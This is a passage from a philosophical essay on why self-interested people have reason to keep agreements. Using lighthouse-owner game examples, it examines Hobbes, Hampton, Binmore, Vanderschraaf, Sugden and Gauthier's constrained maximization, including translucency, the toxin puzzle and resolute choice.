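Exploiting a cooperator is therefore worth 3 − 3α, while cooperating with one is worth 2. Anyone whose α is below 1/3 always defects, even though she may take no pleasure in being ahead. Anyone else will cooperate if she thinks the chance that her partner will cooperate is at least 1/2 + 1/(6α). This threshold falls from 1 when α is 1/3 to 2/3 when α is 1.

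Suppose α is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. One sixth of the population fall below 1/3 and will defect. Since everyone knows this, nobody can expect more than about 83 percent to cooperate, which is too few for anyone whose α is below 1/2 to cooperate. Without those people, at most 62.5 percent will cooperate, and that is too few even for the person who most dislikes inequality. So nobody cooperates, and people can work this out before any of them has met a defector. Schaefer and Sohn prove that when α is spread evenly up to 1, cooperation collapses completely however few people fall below 1/3.

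The result depends heavily on how many people are hard to reassure. If 95 percent of the population had an α of 1 and the rest always defected, the 95 percent would have more than enough trust to keep cooperating. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that some cooperation can survive in populations with a different distribution of preferences.

The model also requires people to reason a long way ahead and to assume that everyone else does the same. If only about 1.5 percent of an evenly spread population always defect, it takes ten rounds of this reasoning to eliminate cooperation. The shortsighted people in Hampton's account would hardly reason that far ahead. The models make it plausible that a few aggressors can start a general war, but they don't show that a few will always be enough.

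They also support the suggestion that a contract could remove a cause of war without changing anyone's character. In the population whose α runs from 0.2 to 1, about 69 percent of pairs could cooperate if people could observe each other's α.

### Choosing a sovereign

People who are too distrustful to share the upkeep of a lamp might seem equally unable to appoint a ruler together. Hampton replies that people do face prisoner's dilemmas in the state of nature, but that choosing a sovereign to get out of it is a coordination problem, in which each person does best by supporting whomever the others support.

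Suppose A and B are the only candidates. Each would most like to rule, but would rather have the other as ruler than have no ruler. If A is sure that B won't give way, A does better by accepting B. Once one of them rules, anyone who refuses to submit faces the ruler and everyone who has already submitted. Zenzinger agrees that at this point even shortsighted people have reason to submit.

People still have to settle on a candidate. Hampton suggests that one side could offer the other a later favour, that they could negotiate, or that they could hold repeated ballots in which people gradually move their votes to the likely winner. The winner will also need people to police the rest, which is dangerous work that everyone would rather leave to someone else. Hampton argues that this need not be a prisoner's dilemma either, and uses Hume's example of neighbours who want to drain a meadow. If the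 job takes two people and one has already agreed, a second neighbour may have good reason to help, because otherwise the meadow will stay wet.

Zenzinger objects that shortsighted people can't take part in any of this. Those who don't recognize a continuing process will hold out in every negotiation and vote for themselves in every ballot. Those who don't care about the future won't give anything up now for a later favour. So prudent people will choose the sovereign, and the others will join only when forced and disobey when they can. Hobbes then needs enough shortsighted people to cause a war but few enough for the prudent to control. Zenzinger doubts that any proportion meets both conditions, particularly if prudent people can recognize one another, since it would then take even more shortsighted people to stop them from cooperating.

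This objection seems too strong. A shortsighted man who sees that everyone around him is about to accept B does better by accepting B today, and he doesn't need foresight to realize this. Zenzinger has a better case about the earlier stages, when nobody is yet the obvious choice. His figures for the proportions are also a worst case, because they don't account for people who merely undervalue the future.

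Explaining compliance as coordination creates a problem for anyone who wants the contract itself to give people a reason to comply. In a passage that Plata Pineda quotes, Hampton distinguishes contracts, in which people trade promises and so acquire moral incentives, from agreements that they keep solely out of self-interest. She thinks Hobbes's theory includes only the second kind. On her account, people obey the sovereign because the others do and because he is armed, and having promised to obey gives them no further reason. The account also leaves the sensible knave free to cheat on his taxes when he is confident that nobody will find out.

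### The same problem in Gauthier

A moral theorist can't rely on a sovereign as easily as Hobbes can, because moral norms apply even when nobody can punish a breach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hampton's dilemma has an analogue for theories such as Gauthier's. Gauthier's parties make concessions to one another because without an agreement they are stuck in a situation that is worse for everyone. Whatever kept them stuck must stop operating once they have agreed.

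Gauthier's bargainers fail to cooperate because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Since they are ideally rational, he can't attribute the failure to foolishness or uncontrolled anger. They still face the dilemma after they agree to cooperate. If neither the payoffs nor greater trust can solve the problem, the parties have to change how they choose. Gauthier therefore argues that rational people will adopt a disposition to keep agreements with others who share it.

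If they can do this after an agreement, it may seem puzzling that they couldn't do it before. One answer is that people who are willing to cooperate still need to know what cooperation requires. Two shipowners who both want to do their share may disagree about whether the one with more ships should buy more of the oil. An agreement removes this obstacle by settling the terms, but whether they comply with those terms still depends on their disposition.

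Hampton doubted that purely self-interested people could acquire such a disposition. She argued that if they valued dealing with one another only for what they got out of it, they probably couldn't motivate themselves to be moral without some natural inclination towards morality. Gauthier assumed non-tuistic preferences so that his theory wouldn't have to rely on any such inclination.

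## Sanctions, repetition and reputation

Gauthier proposes to change how people choose. A less ambitious approach leaves that unchanged and makes breach less advantageous, either by punishing it or by making future cooperation depend on present compliance.

### The price of enforcement

In the original lighthouse example, an owner gains 1/3 by defecting, whatever his partner does. Suppose a harbour master fines anyone who defects, and let *s* be the fine an owner can expect. Defecting is then worth 1 − *s* against a cooperator and 1/3 − *s* against a defector, while cooperating is still worth 2/3 and 0. Cooperating is better in both cases once *s* is above 1/3. The owner no longer has to trust his partner, because buying the oil is better for him even if he is sure his partner won't.

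Since only the expected fine matters, a harbour master who catches one defector in four must charge more than 4/3, which is more than the difference between the best and worst outcomes in the game. Some owners may be unable to pay that much. Heavy penalties also work badly where breach is already common. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) gives the example of Prohibition and argues that when nearly everyone is guilty, each person's chance of being punished is too small to deter him.

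The owners also have to pay the harbour master. If enforcement costs each of them *c*, mutual cooperation is worth 2/3 − *c* to each owner, compared with 1/3 if nobody cooperates. Enforcement is therefore worth having only if *c* is below 1/3. Even if it worked perfectly, a cost of 0.3 would use up nine-tenths of what the owners gain by cooperating.

### Who will punish?

Hobbes gives the job of enforcement to a sovereign, but a sovereign needs helpers. Suppose ten owners share a lamp, and catching a defaulter would preserve an arrangement worth 1/3 to each of them. If whoever catches him would lose 1/2 in the process, the group's total benefit of more than 3 would far exceed that loss, but anyone who did it alone would end up worse off. Each owner would therefore prefer that one of the other nine do it. This is second-order free riding, which means benefiting from the enforcement of a rule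 without helping to enforce it.

Threatening people who refuse to help punish others seems only to raise the same problem again. Zenzinger argues that Hobbes's people will not risk their lives in what he calls the sovereign's punishment cadre unless someone threatens them, and that only a punishment cadre could threaten them. Paying the cadre out of taxes doesn't obviously help either, since someone has to collect the taxes.

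The regress may be a circle, however. A guard who disobeys an order has to fear the other guards, who each have to fear the rest in turn. Obeying can be best for each guard if he expects the others to obey, and then no further layer of guards is needed, but deserting is best if he expects them to desert. The sovereign's power therefore depends on expectations that he can't simply command. Binmore makes a related point about modern states, where a legal system will decay if the duties it gives police officers and judges conflict with their own interests. He is thinking less of bribery than of the slow process by which bureaucracies come to serve the bureaucrats.

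Some punishments avoid the problem because they cost the punisher nothing. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, describes a game based on the collections that some British workers took up for sick workmates before the welfare state. In each period one worker, chosen at random, is sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. Workers who fail to contribute when they should lose their good standing, and the others don't contribute to anyone who has lost it. A worker can regain good standing by making the next contribution required of him. Workers don't have to be persuaded to carry out this punishment, because withholding a contribution saves them money.

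### When a breach ends cooperation

Repeated dealings let people punish in this way. Suppose the two shipowners decide each year whether to buy their share of the oil, and each follows what game theorists call the grim strategy, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever.

Let *w* be the weight an owner gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. It reflects both his patience and the chance that the owners will still be dealing with each other. If he defects now, he gains 1/3 this year but gets 1/3 instead of 2/3 in every later year. The present value of those losses is (1/3)(*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …), or (1/3)*w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when *w*/(1 − *w*) is at least 1, that is, when *w* is at least 1/2.

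The owners may not always discover a breach. In fog, for example, a man at sea can't tell whether the lamp is lit. If his partner detects each breach only with probability *d*, the expected loss falls to *d* times what it was, so *dw*/(1 − *w*) must be at least 1. Rearranging gives *w* ≥ 1/(1 + *d*). If the owners are perfectly patient, so that *w* is simply the chance of another year together, they can also expect *w*/(1 − *w*) further years, which must be at least 1/*d*:

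| Chance of detecting a breach | Lowest *w* at which cooperating pays | Expected further years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 1/10 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 0.99 | 100 |

The calculation assumes that nobody is wrongly accused. If fog made an honest owner look like a cheat one year in twenty, the grim strategy would end cooperation after about twenty years on average, even though both owners had bought oil every year. Sugden's workers follow a more forgiving rule. Binmore observes that people rarely use the grim strategy against members of their own group, because the next offender may be a friend, a relative or themselves.

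According to Binmore, traders in the Antwerp diamond market pass stones to one another for inspection without written contracts, and exclude anyone they suspect of misconduct. A cheat can't escape the consequences by finding a new partner there, because other traders will have heard about him. Hobbes's warning that covenant-breakers will lose their allies relies on the same mechanism. When partners change, *d* is the chance that future partners will hear of the breach.

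Repetition also fails to deter unusually profitable breaches. If *w* is 0.8 and detection is certain, the owner's future cooperation is worth 4/3 to him, so he will breach for any single gain above that. *w* also falls as a relationship nears its end, so an owner about to sell his last ship and move inland has no reason to buy oil.

Repetition also doesn't guarantee that anyone will start to cooperate. If both owners expect the other always to defect, each does best by always defecting. Zenzinger imagines three people who always defect and a fourth who plays tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other person's last move. Each of the three exploits the fourth once, and he never makes up the loss.

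### Binmore's self-policing morality

Binmore builds a theory of morality on these results. He thinks philosophers have spent too long trying to show that rational people would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Such a game lacks the conditions that make cooperation rational, and he compares trying to get round this to asking why strong swimmers drown when their feet are set in concrete. Human beings would not have evolved as social animals if their lives had consisted of such games.

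Binmore's model is a game that people repeat indefinitely. He defines a social contract as a set of common understandings that lets people coordinate on one of the game's equilibria. He argues that when people's aims conflict and no outside power enforces the rules, only an equilibrium can last, because under any other arrangement someone would gain by departing from it. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore 2006) rejects Rawls's idea that people have a natural duty to comply with just institutions, and assumes that they will cheat whenever they can gain by it.

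Binmore supports this with evidence from hunter-gatherer societies. Their members share food, especially meat, fairly equally and without bosses, but he denies that they like giving it away when they are hungry. They hoard it secretly when they think they can get away with it, and otherwise share because the others would punish them. The punishment begins with laughter, continues with a boycott and ends with expulsion. Most sanctions in any society are even milder, such as a slightly gruffer greeting.

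The mathematical basis for the theory is the folk theorem, which several game theorists proved independently in the early 1950s. Each player has a minimax payoff, the most he can secure when the others are trying to keep his payoff as low as possible. In the lighthouse game it is 1/3, because an owner can always defect. The theorem holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least his minimax payoff. Binmore adds that they must be able to monitor one another without too much effort, which is much easier in a small band of foragers than in a city.

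*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* states a stronger version of the folk theorem, for subgame perfect equilibria, in which players would have reason to carry out their threats if the occasion arose. Punishers therefore need not act against their own interests. But *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* objects that with several players the folk theorem's equilibria lack dynamic stability, so a group disturbed from one may not return to it. The article also argues that people are not purely self-regarding, and that evolution has given them an emotional attachment to reciprocity. That would make punishment easier to explain, but the explanation would no longer apply to purely self-interested people.

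### Vanderschraaf's theory of justice as convention

Vanderschraaf defends a related view in *Strategic Justice* (2019). His thesis is that justice is convention, understood as a system of rules that benefit everyone. People have reason to obey these rules because, given that others are expected to obey, obedience serves their own ends. Sugden reduces the theory to four conditions that a rule has to meet:

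1. Everyone follows the rule.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Everyone prefers to follow it if everyone else does.
4. Everyone prefers general obedience to a situation with no rule.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Vanderschraaf treats the situation with no rule as a free-for-all in which people try to gain at one another's expense without even prudent restraint.

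A rule that both shipowners should buy oil meets the fourth condition even if they deal with each other only once, since each prefers 2/3 to 1/3. But it fails the third, because each would rather defect. If they deal with each other repeatedly and *w* is at least 1/2, the rule "buy oil as long as your partner has always done so" can meet all four. The theory makes compliance part of the definition of justice, so a rule isn't a rule of justice if people have no reason to follow it when others do.

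The Foole could still ask about secret breaches. Vanderschraaf gives two replies to a Foole who can hide his identity with the ring of Gyges. The Foole's power of concealment might not last, in which case he would have to fear being found out later. Or the other members of society, unable to tell who is cheating them, might respond to enough injustices by refusing to cooperate with anyone, which would punish him too.

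The second reply deters only a Foole who cheats often enough to undermine cooperation. The sensible knave would cheat far less often than that. The merchant with the burnt record cheats once, and his victims don't know that they have lost anything.

### People who cannot retaliate

Withdrawing cooperation as punishment also protects only people whose cooperation others want. In the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He says that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. Critics of mutual-advantage theories think that infants and people with severe lifelong disabilities are in a similar position.

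Vanderschraaf replies with a game that Sugden explains by modifying his own example of the sick workers. Some workers can never contribute, but the others always treat them as in good standing. Suppose three of ten workers can't contribute, and each contribution takes 1 from the giver and is worth 2 to the recipient. Over ten periods, an able worker is sick once on average. She receives 6 contributions worth 12 in total and gives 9 to the others, for a net gain of 3, so if she is patient enough she will contribute to everyone rather than lose her good standing. If five workers couldn't contribute, she would give 9 and receive contributions worth only 8, and the arrangement would fail.

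The example shows that a stable convention can protect vulnerable people. But if the able workers had excluded the three from the start, each would have contributed 6 and received 12, gaining 6 instead of 3. The rule that protects the three is stable because the others enforce it, and a rule that abandoned them would be just as stable. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* accepts Vanderschraaf's proof that protection is possible, but distinguishes this from a guarantee of protection, which mutual-advantage theorists cannot give. Sugden doubts that the relationship is mutually advantageous, and thinks an obligation of humanity explains it better.

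### Stable and unfair rules

People who can contribute may still get very little. Suppose shipowner B buys his oil every year, while A buys his in only three years out of five. A's average payoff is 0.8 and B's is 0.4. Both do better than the 1/3 each would get without cooperation, but A gains seven times as much as B. If both are patient enough, and each expects the other to stop cooperating after any departure from this pattern, neither will depart from it. B might threaten to hold out for equal terms, but A can make the same threat to keep the unequal ones.

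A stronger party's outside options can allow worse terms for the weaker one. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a game in which each player can guarantee himself €0.10 a round by defecting. If the stronger player can replace a weaker one, the weaker player's guaranteed payoff falls to zero, and arrangements that give him less than €0.10 become stable.

The folk theorem shows how self-interested people can sustain cooperation in repeated games, but it doesn't determine which of the many possible equilibria they should adopt. Binmore acknowledges that the number of equilibria is "embarrassingly large", and holds that norms of fairness evolved to choose among them, though he thinks these norms balance power rather than replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should endorse an equilibrium merely because an evolutionary process produced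 it. Vanderschraaf proposes a further condition to exclude equilibria that are not genuinely just, but Sugden complains that Vanderschraaf hardly explains why mutual advantage would require it. If the condition doesn't derive from mutual advantage, the theory has given a sceptic who cares only about her own advantage no reason to accept it.

### Does this solve the compliance problem?

Gauthier opens *Morals by Agreement* by remarking that "Were duty no more than interest, morals would be superfluous". If people should keep agreements only when it pays, he thinks, morality adds nothing to prudence. Binmore thinks this objection is misconceived, because duty can't rest on moral certainties that exist prior to society, and there are none. In his view, moral codes are the conventions that keep a society working. They add something to prudence even if each person follows them out of interest,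 since a prudent person can't work out what to do until she knows what others expect.

Binmore also denies assuming that people are selfish. A payoff in his games represents whatever a person is trying to achieve, so someone who cares about her partner has different payoffs and may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. If the game is still a prisoner's dilemma once the payoffs include everything she cares about, he argues, it is a tautology that she does best by defecting when it is played only once. This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts his account of rationality, but Gauthier proposes to revise that account.

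Sugden takes a position between them. He reads Hume as holding that interest explains how rules of justice begin in small societies, but can't sustain them alone in large ones, where temptation blinds people to their remote interest in the rules. People then come to feel obliged to obey because they sympathize with the victims of injustice. Sugden's own explanation begins with the resentment we feel when someone deliberately harms us by breaking a rule we had good grounds to expect him to follow. Bystanders who follow the rule share this resentment. Sugden criticizes Vanderschraaf for leaving out the second stage of Hume's explanation, the appeal to sympathy. Including it makes Hume's theory a better account of how people actually behave but, like Baier's defence of Hume, gives a knave who lacks the feeling no reason to comply.

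Sanctions and repetition are not enough for a contractarian who wants to show that everyone has sufficient reason to comply on every occasion. They often make breaking a norm against a person's interests, but whether they do depends on factors such as the chance of detection and the length of the relationship. Binmore can accept this because he is explaining how norms survive, and a norm can survive a good deal of secret cheating. His theory is also useful to reformers, whom he advises to create more situations in which honesty makes sense instead of urging people to be more honest. A public register of debts in the merchant's town would have given the merchant a reason to pay the heirs, but without one, Binmore has no argument that he should pay them.

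## Gauthier's constrained maximization

Gauthier's theory would give the merchant a reason to pay the heirs even without a register of debts. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, approaches the Foole's question by comparing two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer picks the act with the best expected result for herself in each choice. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with those she expects to cooperate, even when defecting would pay more. Gauthier's argument runs roughly as follows:

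1. A rational person can choose how she will make her later choices, as well as choosing particular acts.
2. People who can tell what others are like will cooperate only with constrained maximizers.
3. So a constrained maximizer gains from cooperation that is closed to straightforward maximizers, and she does better overall as long as these gains exceed what she loses when she misjudges someone.
4. It is therefore rational to become a constrained maximizer.
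5. If it is rational to have a disposition, the acts that express it are rational too, including keeping an agreement when breaking it would pay more.

A sceptic who recognizes only instrumental rationality could accept the first four steps of the argument, if the facts about human beings support them. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the fifth.

A constrained maximizer cooperates only if she expects her partner to cooperate, so she buys no oil if she expects him to leave the lamp dark. A straightforward maximizer may keep agreements to protect his future dealings, but he stops buying oil in the year before he sells his last ship. A constrained maximizer in the same position still buys it if she expects her partner to do the same. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) quotes Gauthier's denial that constrained maximization is "straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

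Darwall (2022) presents the argument as one about self-defeat. People who think it is always rational to maximize will often do worse, by their own measure, than people who think it rational to keep beneficial agreements, because others will often make such agreements only with someone who will keep them.

Binmore thinks it is a tautology that a player does best by defecting in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, argues that Gauthier's position is coherent. He takes payoffs to represent what a person would choose in decisions that involve no other rational agent. An owner can prefer 1 to 2/3 in that sense and still cooperate, without contradicting himself, when the outcome also depends on his partner's choice. Whether cooperating is rational is then a substantive question that a definition of payoffs can't settle.

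### Translucency

In an early version of the argument, Gauthier implicitly assumed that people are transparent, meaning that others can see their dispositions. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) reports that Derek Parfit pointed this out, and that Gauthier responded by replacing transparency with translucency, where others can detect a person's disposition with better than chance accuracy but not with certainty. Constrained maximizers will then sometimes trust the wrong people, so Gauthier has to work out how accurate they need to be.

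As in the lighthouse example, let the best payoff be 1 (defecting against a cooperator) and the worst 0 (cooperating with a defector). Let *u*′ be the payoff of mutual defection and *u*″ that of mutual cooperation. Three further quantities describe the population:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other, and so cooperate.
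- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for one of her own kind, while he recognizes her and exploits her.

In every other case both people defect and get *u*′. A constrained maximizer therefore gains *u*″ − *u*′ with probability *rp* and loses *u*′ with probability (1 − *r*)*q*, which makes her expected payoff

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

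A straightforward maximizer does better than *u*′ only when he exploits someone. His expected payoff is

*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

Her payoff is higher than his when *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) is greater than *rq*(1 − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*qu*′. Dividing by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives the condition

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the risk of meeting a straightforward maximizer, and grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. With the lighthouse payoffs, *u*′ is 1/3 and *u*″ is 2/3, so the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*, or 1 + 1/*r*:

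| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 2 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 |
| 1/10 | 11 |
| 1/100 | 101 |

If people could not detect each other's dispositions, a constrained maximizer would have to treat everyone alike. Then *p* could be no higher than *q*, and constraint would never be advantageous, even if everyone else were constrained.

Suppose that *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2. If half the population are constrained maximizers, a constrained maximizer can expect a payoff of about 0.43 and a straightforward maximizer 0.40. If only a tenth are constrained, the payoffs are about 0.30 and 0.35. The constrained maximizer then does worse than the 1/3 she would get if nobody cooperated.

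The formula leaves out the possibility that a constrained maximizer may recognize another who fails to recognize her, so that she cooperates and he defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's argument by allowing for such accidental exploitation. This exploitation does little harm in the lighthouse game, because the two payoffs, 1 and 0, average more than the 1/3 each would get if both defected. If constrained maximizers recognize each other independently, each with probability *a*, and mistake a straightforward maximizer for one of their own kind with probability *b*, constraint is advantageous when *a*/*b* exceeds 1 + 1/*r*, the same threshold as before. Where mutual defection is less bad, such accidents would count against constraint.

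### When everyone is choosing

The calculation treats *r* as a fixed fact about the population. Franssen objects that Gauthier's argument arguably works only for a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is rational and still choosing, each person's best disposition depends on what the others choose. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, the expected payoffs in a meeting between two people are:

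| | Partner is constrained | Partner is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained** | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| **Straightforward** | 0.47 | 0.33 |

This is an assurance game, in which constrained maximizers do better only if they make up more than a third of the population. Gauthier has therefore turned a game in which defecting is always better into one in which people can sustain cooperation if they have enough confidence in each other. This is real progress, but a population of straightforward maximizers could stay that way indefinitely. The first few people to change would be worse off, so a sceptic in that population would have no instrumental reason to go first.

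Gauthier seems to have come to a similar view. Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier later regarded the prisoner's dilemma as the wrong starting point and thought a theory of rational cooperation had to solve an assurance game instead.

### Seeming constrained

In "Deception and Reasons to Be Moral" (1989), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord objects that someone may do better by appearing constrained than by being constrained. Other people respond to what they think someone is like, so a convincing fraud gets the benefits of their trust and remains free to betray it.

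Suppose a deceiver can get constrained maximizers to cooperate with him four times in five, as often as they cooperate with each other. In a population where half the people are constrained maximizers, he can expect a payoff of 0.60, compared with 0.43 for a constrained maximizer. The formula allows for this, because for him *q* is 0.8, but it means that people with different talents have reason to adopt different dispositions. A man who blushes when he lies has good reason to become honest, but a good actor may not.

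Gauthier's best reply is that constrained maximizers have reason to become better at detecting dispositions. As they improve, they cooperate more with each other and are deceived less often. But deceivers have just as much reason to become better at deceiving, and Gauthier can't show from rationality alone that detection will outpace deception. Keeping up a pretence is also tiring, so a deceiver might do better to become the constrained maximizer she pretends to be. This is plausible for many people, but it doesn't show that everyone has sufficient reason to be moral.

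Constrained maximizers must also be able to exclude a straightforward maximizer once they detect him. Uzan-Milofsky imagines athletes who agree not to take steroids. An athlete who suspects one rival of cheating can't take steroids against that rival alone, so his decision also affects the competitors he trusts. Lighthouses raise the same difficulty, since an owner can't darken the lamp only for the ships of known cheats. Uzan-Milofsky complains that Gauthier says almost nothing about how exclusion works or what resources it requires. If it requires many, constrained maximizers will lose some of what they hoped to save by doing without Hobbes's sovereign.

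Exclusion is easier when people choose their partners, as a seller does when he gives credit. If the seller could tell that the merchant was honest, that honesty helped the merchant get the cargo.

### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

The merchant has already received every benefit that his honesty will bring him from this debt, so he can still ask why he should pay the heirs.

Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. He imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so that threats have no effect on him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is not. Holly Smith raises this kind of objection to Gauthier in "Deriving Morality from Rationality"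 (1991). She argues that even if it is rational to form an intention to cooperate, it may not be rational to carry it out.

Unlike a man on drugs, a constrained maximizer understands her situation and thinks about what to do. Gauthier draws on this difference, holding that a fully rational person can examine the standard by which she deliberates and "change that standard in the light of reflection". If maximizing at every choice gives her less of what she wants, she has reason to reject it as her test of what is rational. Once she rejects it, she can keep an agreement without acting irrationally by her own standard.

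Parfit would reply that this confuses whether a view is useful to hold with whether it is true. People might get more of what they want if they stopped trying to get as much as possible on each occasion. That would be a good reason to change how they think, but it wouldn't show that their old view about reasons was false. Similarly, someone might do better in an interview if she overestimated her abilities, but that would not make her estimate correct.

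MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's principle may not even support keeping the agreement. Suppose one owner buys the oil for the first half of the year, and the other is due to buy it for the second half. Constraint was the second owner's best disposition while the first was deciding whether to trust him. Now that she has bought her share, his best disposition is straightforward maximization. If he can switch, he should, and the act that expresses his best disposition is then defection.

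Gauthier can block this only if the disposition is permanent. People have good reason to want permanent dispositions, since nobody will rely on one that disappears as soon as it becomes inconvenient. But MacIntosh thinks this shows only that a person with such a disposition should welcome the prospect of acting irrationally later.

MacIntosh then asks what a disposition to cooperate is, and thinks Gauthier faces a dilemma:

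- It may be a mechanism, such as a strong habit, an ingrained trait or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, which makes the owner buy the oil whatever he wants at the time. His conduct is then constrained, but it is hard to call it voluntary or rational.
- It may be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. The owner then buys the oil because, all things considered, he wants to. His conduct is rational and voluntary, but nothing constrains it.

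Gauthier's text supports both readings. He describes duty as overriding advantage and morality as restraining the pursuit of one's own utility, which suggests that morality limits how far people act on their preferences. But he also says that people comply voluntarily, and defines practical rationality as satisfying one's present preferences as far as possible. MacIntosh thinks the second reading makes better sense of the theory as a whole.

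The preference reading is also the more promising answer to the sceptic, because it does not require revising the theory of rationality. In the lighthouse game, an owner who comes to value keeping faith with a faithful partner at more than 1/3 does better by buying the oil, even on the last occasion. He had an instrumental reason to acquire this preference, because it made others willing to deal with him, and the preference now gives him an instrumental reason to comply.

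But the sceptic has to be able to acquire the preference. People can't usually decide to want something because wanting it would be useful, although they can choose friends and habits that will gradually change them. Gauthier expects upbringing to help by teaching children to feel guilty when they exploit others. A sceptic raised this way may already have a reason to comply. If she wasn't, she has a reason to wish she had been. This still leaves Hampton's doubt about whether people who value each other only as means could motivate themselves in this way.

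### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka, who raised the problem of secret breaches against Hobbes, also devised a puzzle that threatens an earlier step in Gauthier's argument. In "The Toxin Puzzle" (1983), an eccentric billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire can tell what she intends, and he will pay her, if at all, before it is time to drink. She isn't allowed to make a bet or hire a hypnotist to force herself to drink it.

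Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money will no longer depend on whether she drinks, and she will have every reason not to. If she realizes this tonight, it is hard to see how she can intend to drink. Kavka concludes that intentions depend on reasons for acting, so a person can't form one merely because having it would be beneficial.

The merchant was in a similar position when he asked for credit. The seller would deal with him only if he intended to pay, but he knew that he might later have no reason to pay. If Kavka is right, a clear-sighted straightforward maximizer may be unable even to form the intention that Gauthier recommends. She would need some means of changing herself as well as a good argument for doing so.

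Gauthier draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks drinking the toxin is rational, because someone who forms the intention and acts on it ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is much better than getting neither. Since drinking is rational, she can intend to do it.

Many people who think the merchant should pay will find this hard to accept. The cases may seem different because the heirs would gain from his payment and have a claim to it, while nobody gains if she drinks. If so, the intuition that the merchant should pay is partly moral and gives no support to Gauthier's claim about instrumental rationality.

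### Morality inside rationality

Gauthier aims to derive moral constraints "from the non-moral premisses of rational choice" (quoted in Moehler). Uzan-Milofsky objects that he builds morality into his account of rationality. Gauthier understands morality as an impartial constraint on the pursuit of individual interest. His fully rational people pursue mutual advantage and restrain themselves for its sake, so they already accept the constraint that the theory is supposed to derive. She also finds this kind of rationality artificial, because people whose interests conflict with the common advantage will naturally follow their interests.

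The charge is only partly fair, because Gauthier doesn't simply define rational people as cooperative. He argues that people who start by maximizing have reason to adopt constraint because it benefits them. The condition on *p*/*q* contains no moral terms. If the first four steps succeed, a non-moral argument supports acquiring a moral disposition.

The charge has more force against the move from dispositions to acts. Ordinary instrumental reasoning does not require a person to judge her act by the disposition behind it. If the main attraction of doing so is that it lets us call promise-keeping rational, Gauthier has assumed what the sceptic wanted him to prove.

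Fairness raises a similar problem. Gauthier distinguishes broadly compliant people, who will cooperate on any terms that leave them better off than if nobody cooperated, from narrowly compliant people, who hold out for terms that are nearly fair and optimal. He thinks only narrow compliance is rational, partly because broadly compliant people invite exploitation. In the arrangement from the previous section, one shipowner buys oil every year and the other in only three years out of five. The first owner gets 0.4 with this arrangement and only 1/3 without it. If her partner won't offer anything better, she loses money by refusing. Gauthier relies on her partner being equally rational, and so equally unable to insist on better terms for himself. He defends this assumption in his theory of bargaining.

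### Resolute choice

By 1993, according to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier had stopped defending several key parts of *Morals by Agreement*, though he still believed in a contractarian moral theory. Edward McClennen influenced his later work. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen had argued that a rational person can choose a plan and carry it out because she chose it. He calls this resolute choice.

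He contrasts resolute choice with sophisticated choice. A sophisticated person predicts what she will want to do at each later stage and rejects any plan she expects to abandon. Suppose again that one owner buys oil for the first half of the year and the other for the second. If the second owner is sophisticated, he foresees that he will default once his partner has done her share. His partner foresees it too and refuses to go first. They could pay a harbour master 0.3 each to enforce the agreement, leaving each with about 0.37. If both are resolute and know it, each can keep the whole 2/3.

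Thus a resolute person does better than a sophisticated one with the same preferences. McClennen's account also avoids suggesting that she has installed a mechanism in herself. When her turn comes, she still knows that she would do better by defaulting, and she decides to follow the plan anyway.

The sceptic can ask why she should carry out the plan. McClennen replies that she is assuming separability, the principle that a person should evaluate the rest of a plan as if she had just arrived at that point with no plan behind her. He denies that instrumental rationality includes this principle, because people who accept it predictably get less of what they want.

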